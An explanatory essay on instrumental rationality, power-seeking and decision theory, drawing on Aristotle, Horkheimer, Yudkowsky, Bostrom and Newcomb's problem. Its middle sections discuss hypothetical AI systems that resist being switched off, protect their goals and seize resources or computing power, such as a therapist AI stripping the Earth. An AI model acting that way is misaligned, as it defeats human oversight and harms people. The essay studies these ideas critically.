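Participants thought a rational person maximises her own preferences and ignores the social setting. They thought a reasonable person balances what she wants against fairness and the particulars of the case. Their conclusions about good judgment in the games therefore depended on which word the researchers used. They favoured a rational person to represent their own side in a dispute, but wanted a reasonable one to represent the other side.

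In *The reasonable irrationality principle*, a summary for general readers published in TheScienceBreaker, Grossmann concludes that people often prefer to be reasonable even at the expense of being rational. This is true if "rational" means what his participants took it to mean, which resembles the narrow reading of success. On the broad reading, someone who splits the money because she cares about fairness is no less rational for doing so, since fairness is one of the things she wants. She would have trouble explaining this to most of Grossmann's participants, who might understand her better if she said she was trying to be reasonable.

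## Checking whether the pursuit of a goal does harm

A player who splits the money because she values fairness is unlikely to hurt anyone, but people can pursue worse goals just as skilfully. Pursuing a goal can do harm in three ways. The end may be bad, or the end may be good but the means harmful. The agent may also hurt other people by getting or using power and resources, which help with almost any end.

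Defining success broadly, as acting on all of one's values, doesn't prevent bad ends, because a cruel agent's values count too. It helps more against harmful means, since an agent who cares about other people has to consider what her plan does to them. But she may misjudge the plan, and then only a standard for her own conduct will stop her. The broad definition does less to restrain the pursuit of power, because someone who wants to do a lot of good has many uses for power.

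### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle described cleverness as skill in choosing the means to achieve whatever goal one has set. He praised it when the goal is noble and called it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A burglar who brings the right tools is clever, and he may calculate correctly and get exactly what he wanted, but Aristotle would say that he has got himself a great evil.

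Practical wisdom includes cleverness, but it also requires a correct view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thought that only a good person has this view, because wickedness deceives people about the ends they reason from. He concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also thought that good impulses can do harm without wisdom. A child may be naturally brave or generous, but without reason these qualities are like a strong body that falls hard because it can't see where it is going.

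The definition of instrumental rationality used so far describes cleverness. Amartya Sen mocked the idea that this is all there is to rationality by imagining an "instrumental rationalist" who sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife and advises him to use a sharper one. Aristotle could tell the man that his end is wrong, but he couldn't easily persuade a clever crook, because he thinks bad character prevents people from seeing the right end. If he is right, a bad person who examines her own values will probably approve of them, and she would learn more by asking the people her actions will harm.

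### Horkheimer's complaint about modern reason

Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher who helped found the Frankfurt School of social theory, thought that modern people had come to see reason as only the fitting of means to purposes. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) called this skill subjective reason and contrasted it with objective reason, which he found in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They believed that the world has a rational order and that we can judge a person's aims by how well those aims fit that order. For someone who believes only in subjective reason, no aim is reasonable in itself, and two aims can be compared only as means to a third. To her, saying that justice is better than injustice sounds as empty as saying that an egg is better than milk.

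Horkheimer's main worry was political. He argued that if reason judges only means, nobody can raise an objection founded on reason when powerful economic groups find it useful to abolish majority rule and set up a dictatorship. Fear for their own interests might hold the groups back, he thought, but otherwise they would be foolish to pass up a coup that was likely to work.

The broad reading answers part of this charge. Horkheimer thought subjective reason takes the self-preservation of an individual or a community for granted as its purpose. But an industrialist may also care about her fellow citizens, or about living under laws she didn't buy. She then has reasons of her own to leave democracy alone, even if a coup would make her richer.

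However, another industrialist may not care about any of this, and on the broad reading his coup would succeed. On Hume's view, he would be wicked but not irrational. Horkheimer thought this left democracy without a foundation. A follower of Hume could reply that the older foundation didn't protect people very well either. Aristotle used his belief in a natural order of ends to defend slavery, and Horkheimer himself admitted that reason had never really directed society. Still, Horkheimer was right that an instrumental theory can't fault the reasoning of a tyrant who knows what he wants and how to get it.

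### Why humans should distrust a convenient conclusion

Many people who do harm for a cause have good goals. Suppose Nadia runs a charity that treats malaria, and its largest donor is losing interest. She could keep the donor and save her own job by exaggerating last year's results. She thinks the money would save lives and the lie would hurt nobody.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gave a reason to distrust conclusions like Nadia's. He thought humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should have power for the good of the group, but to use it for their own benefit once they have it. A revolutionary may honestly despise the corrupt rulers he overthrows and become corrupt himself without planning to, because ancestors who behaved like this left more descendants. Yudkowsky described such people as running on "corrupted hardware".

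If he is right, the fact that a self-serving act seems to be for the common good is weak evidence that it is. He therefore recommended flat prohibitions, such as a rule, adopted for the good of the tribe, against cheating to seize power even for the good of the tribe. The rule deliberately covers acts that really would benefit the tribe, because if it covered only acts that *seem* to, people would answer that theirs really would.

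To see how such a rule could do good overall, suppose that 1,000 people are in Nadia's position and that lying would do more good than harm in only 10 of the cases. Nine of those 10 people realise this. A fifth of the other 990 wrongly believe that lying would do more good than harm, because it would also benefit them personally. So 207 people conclude that they should lie, but only 9 of them are right. A rule against lying would prevent 198 harmful lies at the loss of 9 justified ones. It is the better policy unless a justified lie does more than 22 times as much good as an unjustified lie does harm.

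If Nadia says that the stakes in her case are that high, she is relying on her own estimate, which the same bias could distort. She therefore needs to adopt the rule before she meets a case that tempts her. The argument is weakest in its assumption about how common the bias is. If only one in a thousand of the other 990 people misjudged the lie, the rule would prevent about one bad lie and nine good ones. Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary story and a general appeal to history, but he didn't measure how often people make this mistake.

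Yudkowsky also considered the standard philosophical challenge in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five others. One could reply that a human can never be certain of this. Yudkowsky thought this reply evaded the question, because life does force such choices on people. For example, any legal system that jails the guilty must accept some risk of jailing the innocent.

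Yudkowsky remained a consequentialist, since he defended his prohibitions by their results. He imagined minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate how much they harm others when they act for their own benefit. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen, so they would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore belongs to the outcome version of the broad reading, with a rule added to correct for bias. In the conduct version, Nadia's reason to be honest is instead that she objects to deceiving people who trust her. Both reasons usually lead to the same act. But if several careful people with nothing to gain checked her calculation and agreed that the lie would do good, Yudkowsky's reason for refusing would become much weaker, while her objection to deceiving the donor would be unchanged.

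### Scientists who lie for the truth

Good ends can lead to dishonest means even if nobody is biased. In *On Fraud*, Bright (2016) showed this with a mathematical model of science. Many writers blame scientific fraud on the desire for credit and want scientists to care more about truth. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois argued in 1898 that truth should be their only aim. Bright asked whether such a change of motive would reduce fraud.

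In his model, each scientist privately receives evidence favouring one answer to a shared question and then publishes an answer. The field accepts an answer according to how many scientists published it. A credit seeker wants the field to accept the answer she published, while a truth seeker wants it to accept the true answer, whoever published it. A mixed type wants the field to accept the answer she published, and wants that answer to be true. A scientist has an incentive to commit fraud if she would do best by publishing an answer other than the one her evidence favoured.

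Suppose three economists are studying whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and the field will accept the majority answer. The answer from Lena's study is yes. She expects one colleague to publish yes and the other no, so whichever answer she publishes will be the majority answer. But she distrusts her study and thinks there is an 80% chance that the true answer is no. Getting what she wants is worth 1 point to her, and committing fraud would subtract 0.1 points because she might be exposed.

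| What Lena wants | Publishes "yes", as she found | Publishes "no", against her findings |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1 | 0.9 |
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Lena should lie if she cares about the truth, but she should be honest if she wants only credit, since the field will accept whichever answer she publishes.

Now suppose she expects both colleagues to publish "no". The field will accept that answer whatever she does. If she wants credit, she should lie to join the majority. If she wants only truth, lying has drawbacks and gains her nothing, so she shouldn't lie. In these two cases, caring about truth removes the incentive to lie when Lena can't influence the field and creates one when she can. Bright points out that fraud by influential scientists is likely to do the most damage, so this change is for the worse.

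Bright also proved that a scientist who wants only truth has an incentive to lie in fewer situations than one who wants both truth and credit, which partly supports Du Bois. And if scientists were almost certain of their own results, caring about truth would give them no incentive to lie. Bright doesn't recommend making scientists this certain, because they would trust their own results even if everybody else in the field had found the opposite.

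He gives a historical example of people altering evidence to help others see the truth. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, makers of scientific atlases often drew an idealised specimen instead of the one in front of them because they feared readers would mistake the quirks of a single plant for features of the species. They could do this openly because their colleagues considered it good practice. A scientist who did the same today would probably have to hide it.

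The model doesn't show that truth seekers lie more often than credit seekers. Whether they do depends on how often scientists both distrust their own results and believe they can sway the field. Grietzer, in The Gradient, overstates Bright's result when he says it demonstrates that a community of scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably turn to propaganda, threats and bribery. In other models, the desire for credit can also encourage misconduct. In *Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science*, high-status academics find it easier to gain more status, so questionable research can be worthwhile over a career even if it isn't for any single paper.

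In real life, Lena would also have the better option of publishing her results and explaining why she distrusts them. If she cares only about the field reaching the truth, she may reject this option because the field might ignore her doubts. Considering other consequences gives her some reason to be honest, since her colleagues would treat a false report as fresh evidence and become more confident than they should be. But she might accept their overconfidence if it came with the right answer. She has a firmer reason to report what she found if she regards honest reporting as part of doing science well.

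### Gathering power for a good cause

Money, allies and influence help with almost any goal, so a person who wants to do a lot of good always has some reason to acquire them. In July 2025 a contributor to LessWrong complained that its members neglected to do so. Many of them wanted to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The contributor argued that a person could have ten times the effect by getting ten others to work on the problem instead of spending three years or more on a doctorate. On this view, a billionaire who can hire researchers might do more than an outstanding researcher.

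Raymond Arnold, who wrote *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, answered that people in the community had tried this often and that some of the results were terrible. They had interested Elon Musk in AI, and Arnold believed this had contributed to the creation of OpenAI, which he thought had been very bad for the world. Later, the person who seemed most likely to gain real power was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give most of it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Arnold concluded that people who focus on winning soon begin to seek power and reason badly, though he still thought winning matters.

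The contributor replied that people who don't know how to gain influence without doing damage should study the problem more, because power helps with any goal and it is important to find good ways of getting and using it. Another participant noted that researchers who say money isn't what they need still depend on somebody's money for their salaries. A third preferred to recruit promising people one at a time, because publicity had attracted powerful people who misunderstood the problem.

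Arnold's evidence is thin, because he named a few disasters from one community and nobody in the exchange compared them with cases where people gained influence and used it well. Many people would also dispute his view of OpenAI. But Bankman-Fried's case closely fits Yudkowsky's warning. Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2008 that he didn't steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. After FTX collapsed, members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, linked to his essay in posts condemning fraud.

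Power is also harder to control than most means. There is no obvious point at which to stop seeking it, because a little more nearly always helps, and people who depend on a powerful person may be afraid to correct her. In Grietzer's example, a government sets up a secret police force to protect democracy from agitators. The government rewards the police with more funding whenever they report finding an agitator, and they may grow strong enough to distort the policy they were meant to serve.

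On the broad reading, an agent who cares about other people should stop gathering power when it harms them more than it helps them. If she also values leaving them free to make their own decisions, she should refuse some kinds of power altogether. But she may still overestimate how well she will use the power she does accept. She could write down what it is for and when she would give it up, much as Ruth did with her dinners, and it would be safer still if somebody else could take it away.

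### Bostrom's two claims about AI

Yudkowsky exempted well-designed AI systems from his warning. He thought the tendency to become corrupt is a biological adaptation that wouldn't appear in an AI on its own. One reader objected that corruption might instead come from competition in general, and so affect competing AIs too. An AI might still have reason to seek power even if power couldn't corrupt it.

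In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

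He allowed some exceptions. A very simple machine might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that people could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume being right about ends. Bostrom didn't say whether Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational. He needed to claim only that such a man could be excellent at planning. There might also be moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could be excellent at planning without being able to understand those truths.

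Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The sand-counting machine has reason to stay in existence, because it can't count if somebody switches it off. It also has reason to protect its goal, because it would count less sand if somebody made it care about shells instead, and to gather energy and computing power, which would let it count faster and check its work. It can pursue all of these without feeling fear or greed. Bostrom compared such goals to filing a tax return, which few people have a natural drive to do but many do because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

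Together, the two claims imply that a machine could harm people without malice. It might use resources they need or stop them from switching it off. However, its incentive to gather resources depends on its goal and circumstances. A machine whose only goal is to make one pot of tea gains little from taking over a power station, and a machine that still depends on people may lose more by alarming them than it gains from the resources.

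Bostrom also described cases in which an agent has reason to change its own goals. For example, if potential partners wouldn't otherwise trust it, it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let them verify the change. It would then resemble Gauthier's constrained maximiser. But it would have this reason only if it needed partners.

### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argue that people who predict an AI catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass humans and escape their control refers to general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal refers only to skill at reaching goals. A person raised to care only about paperclips could come to wonder whether paperclips matter, and Müller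 and Cannon see no reason why a generally superintelligent machine couldn't do the same.

Müller and Cannon also ask how a machine with only instrumental intelligence could threaten humanity. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go far better than any human, but have no information about the world beyond the board. The comparison is dated, since language models can now discuss almost any subject people write about. They accept, however, that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

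Müller and Cannon's reply works only if a machine that can judge its goals would do so, reach conclusions that humans could accept, and act on them. The ability to reflect doesn't guarantee this, since the imagined parent who decided to break a child's will had also reflected honestly. A machine also needs a standard for judging its goals. If it uses the goals it already has, then on Bostrom's account it will usually have reason to keep them. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would need something like Parfit's view that some ends are mistaken in themselves, and they would need to show that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise the mistake and care about it.

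*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) challenges the definition of intelligence as only a means to whatever ends an agent has. It calls this view the "instrumentality thesis" and regards adopting it as a choice based on values. People could decide instead that intelligence includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, and then try to build machines that question their instructions instead of obeying them.

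This is a good reason to think about what kind of machine to build, but changing the definition wouldn't make a sand-counting machine harmless. Bostrom had already allowed that a system might fall short of full rationality and still be very powerful. The proposal also depends on builders being able to produce good judgment as well as independence, because a machine that can reject bad goals can also reject good ones.

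### Whether many values keep one another in check

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects to the idea of a mind with one overriding goal. Animals evolve many separate tendencies, such as hunger, fear and a dislike of bitter berries, which may be poisonous, rather than a single measure of success that governs everything they do. These tendencies often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this is useful because each one keeps the others from going to extremes. For example, fear makes an animal that is approaching food run away if it hears a twig crack.

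Heylighen also argues that a mind with a single goal couldn't cope with the world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Life outside chess is far more complicated. To remove every possible obstacle, a paperclip machine would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes and everything else that might go wrong, along with the side effects of each precaution. Replacing wood with metal, for example, would stop the termites but increase the risk of rust. Heylighen thinks that living things avoid such endless searches because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant.

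He argues that language models avoid the search in a similar way, by continuing a text with whatever is plausible in its context. They learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with knowledge. A model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory won't propose using people as raw material, because hardly anything in its training would make that a plausible next step.

The chess example weakens Heylighen's argument about search. Chess programs beat every human while pursuing the single goal of winning, even though they can't examine every sequence of moves. An agent doesn't need to find the best possible plan to be dangerous, and it can gather money or computing power without listing every obstacle. Heylighen could answer that methods that work in chess may not work elsewhere, and he does note that such shortcuts usually depend on the particular problem. But how well a single-minded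 agent could manage in the wider world is then an engineering question that the number of possible sequences doesn't settle.

The rest of Heylighen's reply depends on AI systems continuing to select what is plausible in human writing. He acknowledges that pushing a system to maximise one measure encourages it to exploit loopholes, and he advises developers not to do it. But the orthogonality thesis also covers machines that unwise developers might build. Having many values also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since humans have the mixture of competing values he describes and some of them become tyrants.

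### Whether a rational agent needs a final goal

Grietzer denies that rational agents must have final goals. He thinks people usually act within practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards for judging what to do next. If an AI cared about mathematics as he thinks human mathematicians do, it would try to influence the future of mathematics only by producing excellent work. Bostrom's argument would then be much weaker, because taking over the planet to get more computing power isn't a way of doing mathematics well.

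Deciding what counts as doing mathematics is difficult, as Grietzer admits. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers and then use up the Earth's resources for computation. Every practice also needs outside support, such as offices and money, and whoever provides it might do so ruthlessly. In one of Grietzer's examples, an AI marriage therapist looks after a couple on Mars with great care but strips the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist for them.

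Grietzer's solution is to add virtues that apply to every practice, so that the therapist would have to gather its resources kindly, honestly and peacefully. This solution includes his decision rule for kindness, which can still permit some unkind acts. The therapist would need to recognise that stripping the Earth is unkind to people outside the marriage, and to care about this more than about becoming a better therapist. Grietzer expects such virtues to be stable where kind acts reliably lead to more kindness, but kindness may bring few advantages to a machine powerful enough to take what it wants.

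## Judging an agent by results

A kind agent may end up with less than a ruthless one. We can't infer much from this about which of them chose better, because they may have wanted different things. Even if we know exactly what an agent wanted and how much of it she got, her results may not reflect how well she chose.

### A good bet that loses

In the coin-toss experiment by Baba Shiv and others, a player could keep a dollar or bet it on a toss that returned either nothing or $2.50. Suppose Mara bets her dollar and loses it, while Leo keeps his. Leo has more money, so his actual success is higher. But if both of them wanted money and could easily spare a dollar, Mara made the better choice, because the bet returns $1.25 on average, which made her expected success higher than Leo's.

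Expected success depends on the choice and on what the agent had reason to believe when she made it. Actual success also depends on chance, such as how a coin lands. Someone who wins the lottery still made a poor bet, since a typical ticket returns less on average than it costs.

The two kinds of success coincide more often when a bet is repeated. If Mara bets on 20 tosses, she has a 13% chance of finishing with less money than she started with. Over 100 tosses, the chance is under 2%, so if she is still behind by then, she should wonder whether the coin is fair. More generally, people who keep losing should eventually doubt their estimates of what to expect, even if their choices were excellent according to those estimates.

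Everyone can agree that Mara's bet was good. Results are harder to interpret when people want the same thing and know the same facts but still disagree about which choice is better.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. The puzzle led Yudkowsky to write that rational agents should win.

You are looking at two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside, and if it expected you to take both, it left that box empty. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for those who take two. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

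Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by how likely it is given that you make a certain choice:

one box = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On this calculation you should take one box. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about, and your choice can't put a million dollars in a box that the predictor filled or left empty yesterday:

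| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so you should take both no matter how likely you think the million is.

The two theories conflict even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that the evidential theory favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

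Philosophers remain divided: in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 39% of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one, while many of the rest gave some other answer. Among the 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 73% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one, according to the breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

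In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Everyone can see this in advance, so one-boxers conclude that something must be wrong with reasoning that leaves people so much poorer. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), put their taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, who took both boxes, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million, because there was no million for them to take when they chose. They are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If a predictor is good at spotting irrational people and likes to reward them, they will get rich, but that doesn't make them rational.

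Lewis hoped one-boxers would at least accept that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he decided that they don't have to. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by the evidential standard. Once people believe this, making that choice becomes strong evidence that the million is there, which makes it rational by the same standard. The predictor therefore can't carry out its policy. A one-boxer can consistently say that nobody can reward irrationality richly unless the reward comes as a surprise, and the two-boxers weren't surprised. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

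Later philosophers have asked when it is fair to compare people's results. An heir who loses half his fortune may still be richer than a nurse who invests her savings well. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, therefore distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Two-boxers defend their choice by arguing that one-boxers mostly had a better opportunity, since a million dollars was waiting for them. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer in an imagined debate eventually claims that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, rather than how much they have.

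This defence is convincing only if the million counts as part of a person's circumstances rather than as something her decision makes a difference to. One-boxers deny this. They think a decision matters partly for what it indicates, so they reject comparing only people who faced the same boxes.

Each side has also looked for problems in which the other loses money. Wells describes one in which, he argues, followers of the evidential theory end up poorer, and not because they had worse opportunities. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two cases against the causal theory. In the simpler case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At most one box is empty, so the buyer must think that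 at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. By the causal theory, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys a box. But 75% of the time the seller has predicted his choice and left that box empty, so on average he gets back only 75 cents for his dollar.

A causal theorist can say that the buyer had poor opportunities, but this defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem because the buyer could have kept his dollar by not buying.

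### Asking what is being compared

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He suggests imagining a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and asking how much money people would then receive on average.

In Newcomb's problem, which theory gives better results depends on how much a change of theory affects the prediction. Suppose everyone switches from the evidential theory to the causal one. They each gain the $1,000 in the transparent box, but the predictor may now be more likely to leave the other box empty instead of putting $1,000,000 in it. People do better with the causal theory only if that likelihood rises by less than 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. They therefore do better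 with the causal theory if the predictor relies on their age and sex, which stay the same, but almost certainly do better with the evidential theory if the predictor can tell how they reason.

Lewis could accept all this and still take both boxes. If he had known about the predictor a week earlier, he might have had good reason to turn himself into a one-boxer, just as the man in Schelling's case had good reason to take a drug that made the robber's threats useless. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by how much people gain from following them, whereas Lewis was asking what to do once the boxes are in front of you.

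Neal thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem has lasted 57 years because people discuss it too abstractly. A real predictor could work from statistics, for example by learning that most philosophy students take both boxes and leaving the opaque box empty for most of them. A philosophy student who took one box would then probably get nothing, and anyone who knew how the predictor worked could foresee this. Neal describes more careful versions in which participants can't work out the prediction from what they know about themselves, and argues that they should still take both boxes.

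Neal treats a nearly perfect predictor differently, because he thinks it would have to simulate each person's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulated one. If you were the simulated one, your choice would determine whether the real person found a million dollars. Even the causal theory would then recommend taking one box. This is a neat explanation of why both answers attract people, but it depends on a disputed view of consciousness, and many two-boxers would say it changes the problem.

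Yudkowsky proposed a weaker wording in 2023, in which how much you are winning is a "sanity check" on how rational you can claim to have been. The check only sets an upper limit on that claim. Someone who keeps losing should make modest claims about her reasoning, but winning doesn't show that she reasons well, since she may have been lucky or started with more advantages.

He added that anyone who says the winning strategy isn't the rational one should check the meaning of her words as well as her reasoning. A two-boxer can pass this test by saying that taking both boxes *is* the winning choice, because it gets her $1,000 more than she would have had otherwise. The one-boxer will point to the people who leave with a million. Both agree that only money counts, but they use "winning" for different comparisons.

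### Four meanings of "winning"

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, think the same trouble arises whenever people try to choose methods of reasoning by asking which ones win. They consider four things winning might mean.

Instrumental rationality might mean avoiding plans that are certain to leave you worse off than some other plan. Suppose a woman will pay a dollar to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps she has tea again and is three dollars poorer, and she can repeat this until her money runs out. She is plainly making a mistake, but avoiding it leaves nearly everything else open. Two forecasters can both avoid sure losses even if one puts the chance of rain at 90% and the other at 10%, and so can people with opposing values, such as a saint and a tyrant.

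Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Mathematicians have proved that some methods approach the best possible results if the agent can keep trying things and seeing how they turn out. But many important choices can't be repeated. Ruth can't raise Daniel several times and compare the results. The AI safety researchers Clifton and DiGiovanni worry about whether a measure meant to make an advanced AI system safer might lead to catastrophe, after which nobody could count on a second attempt.

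A third possibility is that a method wins if it has worked well so far. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that past success matters only if its causes are still present. Going with your gut may be a good way to judge people and a poor way to pick stocks, partly because human intuition about character has had much more chance to become accurate. But this explanation rests on beliefs about what causes success. If we justify those beliefs by saying that our way of forming beliefs has worked well, we again need a reason to expect it to keep working.

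Finally, people sometimes judge a method by whether it recommends what they already think is right. Clifton and DiGiovanni object to this while defending the view that it can be reasonable to give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone who does this and wants to help everyone impartially may have no idea whether an action will do more good than harm in the very long run. Critics say that any method with this result must be wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that if we judge actions by their consequences, we can't reject a method just because we dislike what it recommends.

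Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than winning. One is Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. Another is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. What we expect to win depends partly on which of these principles we accept. When the principles don't settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgment.

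Their case is strong for the first three meanings. It is weaker for the fourth, because their stated reason for accepting their own principles, that their "philosophical conscience can't deny them", sounds a lot like an intuition. If intuitions can support a general principle, they can presumably also count against one with absurd results, and philosophers test principles against cases all the time.

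Some readers thought Clifton and DiGiovanni were attacking a view nobody held. One wrote that the two seemed to be arguing with someone, but it wasn't clear who. Another didn't know anybody who believed that avoiding sure losses was enough to decide what to do, and complained that phrases like "we often encounter claims" didn't identify who made the claims. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered with quotations, including one from a writer who rejected a theory because it implied that a kind person might just as well support a *For* Malaria Foundation as the Against Malaria Foundation.

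The readers were probably right about sure losses, since people usually treat avoiding them as one requirement among several. But another reader traced the essay to a view people do hold, that taking one box is objectively better because it gets you more money. Lewis had shown in 1981 why that argument can't settle the matter by itself.

### Whether life is a good test of thinking

Arnold's doubts about winning are more practical. In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, he considers people who are trying to learn to think better and want to know whether they are improving. If they judge by how well their lives are going, they will find out slowly, and the result will depend mostly on things other than how well they think. *Extreme Rationality*, an earlier essay from the same community, lists height, hairstyle, social skills and IQ among these. It suggests that training in careful reasoning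 may not help a person succeed any more than good fashion sense does.

One success can be weak evidence that a person reasons well. Suppose 1,000 people start businesses. A hundred of them reason well and each have a 60% chance of succeeding, while the other 900 each have a 20% chance. On average, 60 of the good reasoners succeed, but so do 180 of the others. Learning only that someone's business succeeded therefore raises the probability that she is a good reasoner from 10% to 25%. If she succeeded with five businesses in a row, and the chances were independent, the probability would be about 96%. But few people start five businesses, and it can take years to find out whether one has succeeded.

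A trader replied to Arnold that people should therefore practise in fields where feedback is quick and fairly accurate. He recommended poker, trading and research on questions where one's own money is at stake, and said these had helped him greatly. This is good advice for anyone who can afford the losses. But traders who went broke are less likely to write such comments, and even poker is a noisy test of skill. A good player who wins an average of 5 units per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90 units, has about a 29% chance of being behind after 10,000 hands and about a 4% chance after 100,000.

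It is also unclear how well skill at poker carries over to other problems. Arnold thinks careful reasoning matters most where information is scarce and the usual advice is inadequate, such as in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic or in making AI systems safe. Feedback on such problems tends to come slowly or too late. A poker player learns to handle uncertainty about cards, but she already knows which cards are in the deck, whereas people early in the pandemic had to work out what they were uncertain about.

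Arnold adds that even if someone learns to reason better, the benefits may not outweigh the effort within her lifetime. The trader's answer about people who win by copying their neighbours was that deciding whom to copy is a large part of rationality. The two may not disagree much, because Arnold accepts that copying a neighbour can be rational and denies only that success gained this way shows that studying rationality helped.

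### Decision skill and life outcomes

Luck matters less when researchers compare many people. In *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) used data from 360 adults in Pittsburgh who did six kinds of hypothetical decision task. Some tasks tested whether participants changed their answers when the researchers described the same choice differently, and others tested whether they stuck with a bad plan because they had already spent money on it. Participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, mostly over the past ten years, from blisters after sunburn to bankruptcy.

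For most outcomes, the researchers counted only people who could have experienced them, so that nobody got credit for never missing a flight if they had never flown. The table compares the half of the participants who did worse on the tasks with the half who did better:

| | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Divorced | 26.2% | 9.3% |
| Spent a night in a jail cell | 13.1% | 2.9% |
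| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Locked keys in the car | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| Had over $5,000 of credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% |
| Average of all 41 outcomes | 32.3% | 24.8% |

Of the 41 outcomes, 33 were more common in the lower-scoring half, often by a large margin. Credit card debt was one of the exceptions, perhaps because banks offer higher credit limits to people with good incomes.

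Poverty could explain some of the pattern, since it forces people into harder choices and makes mistakes more harmful. In this sample, people with lower social and economic status did considerably worse on the decision tasks (a correlation of −0.52), so it is difficult to separate the effects of poverty from those of decision skill. When Parker and colleagues controlled for age and status, the link between decision skill and bankruptcy almost vanished, but the link with getting more than five speeding tickets hardly changed. Across all 41 outcomes, people with better decision skills still had fewer bad ones, though the relationship was weaker.

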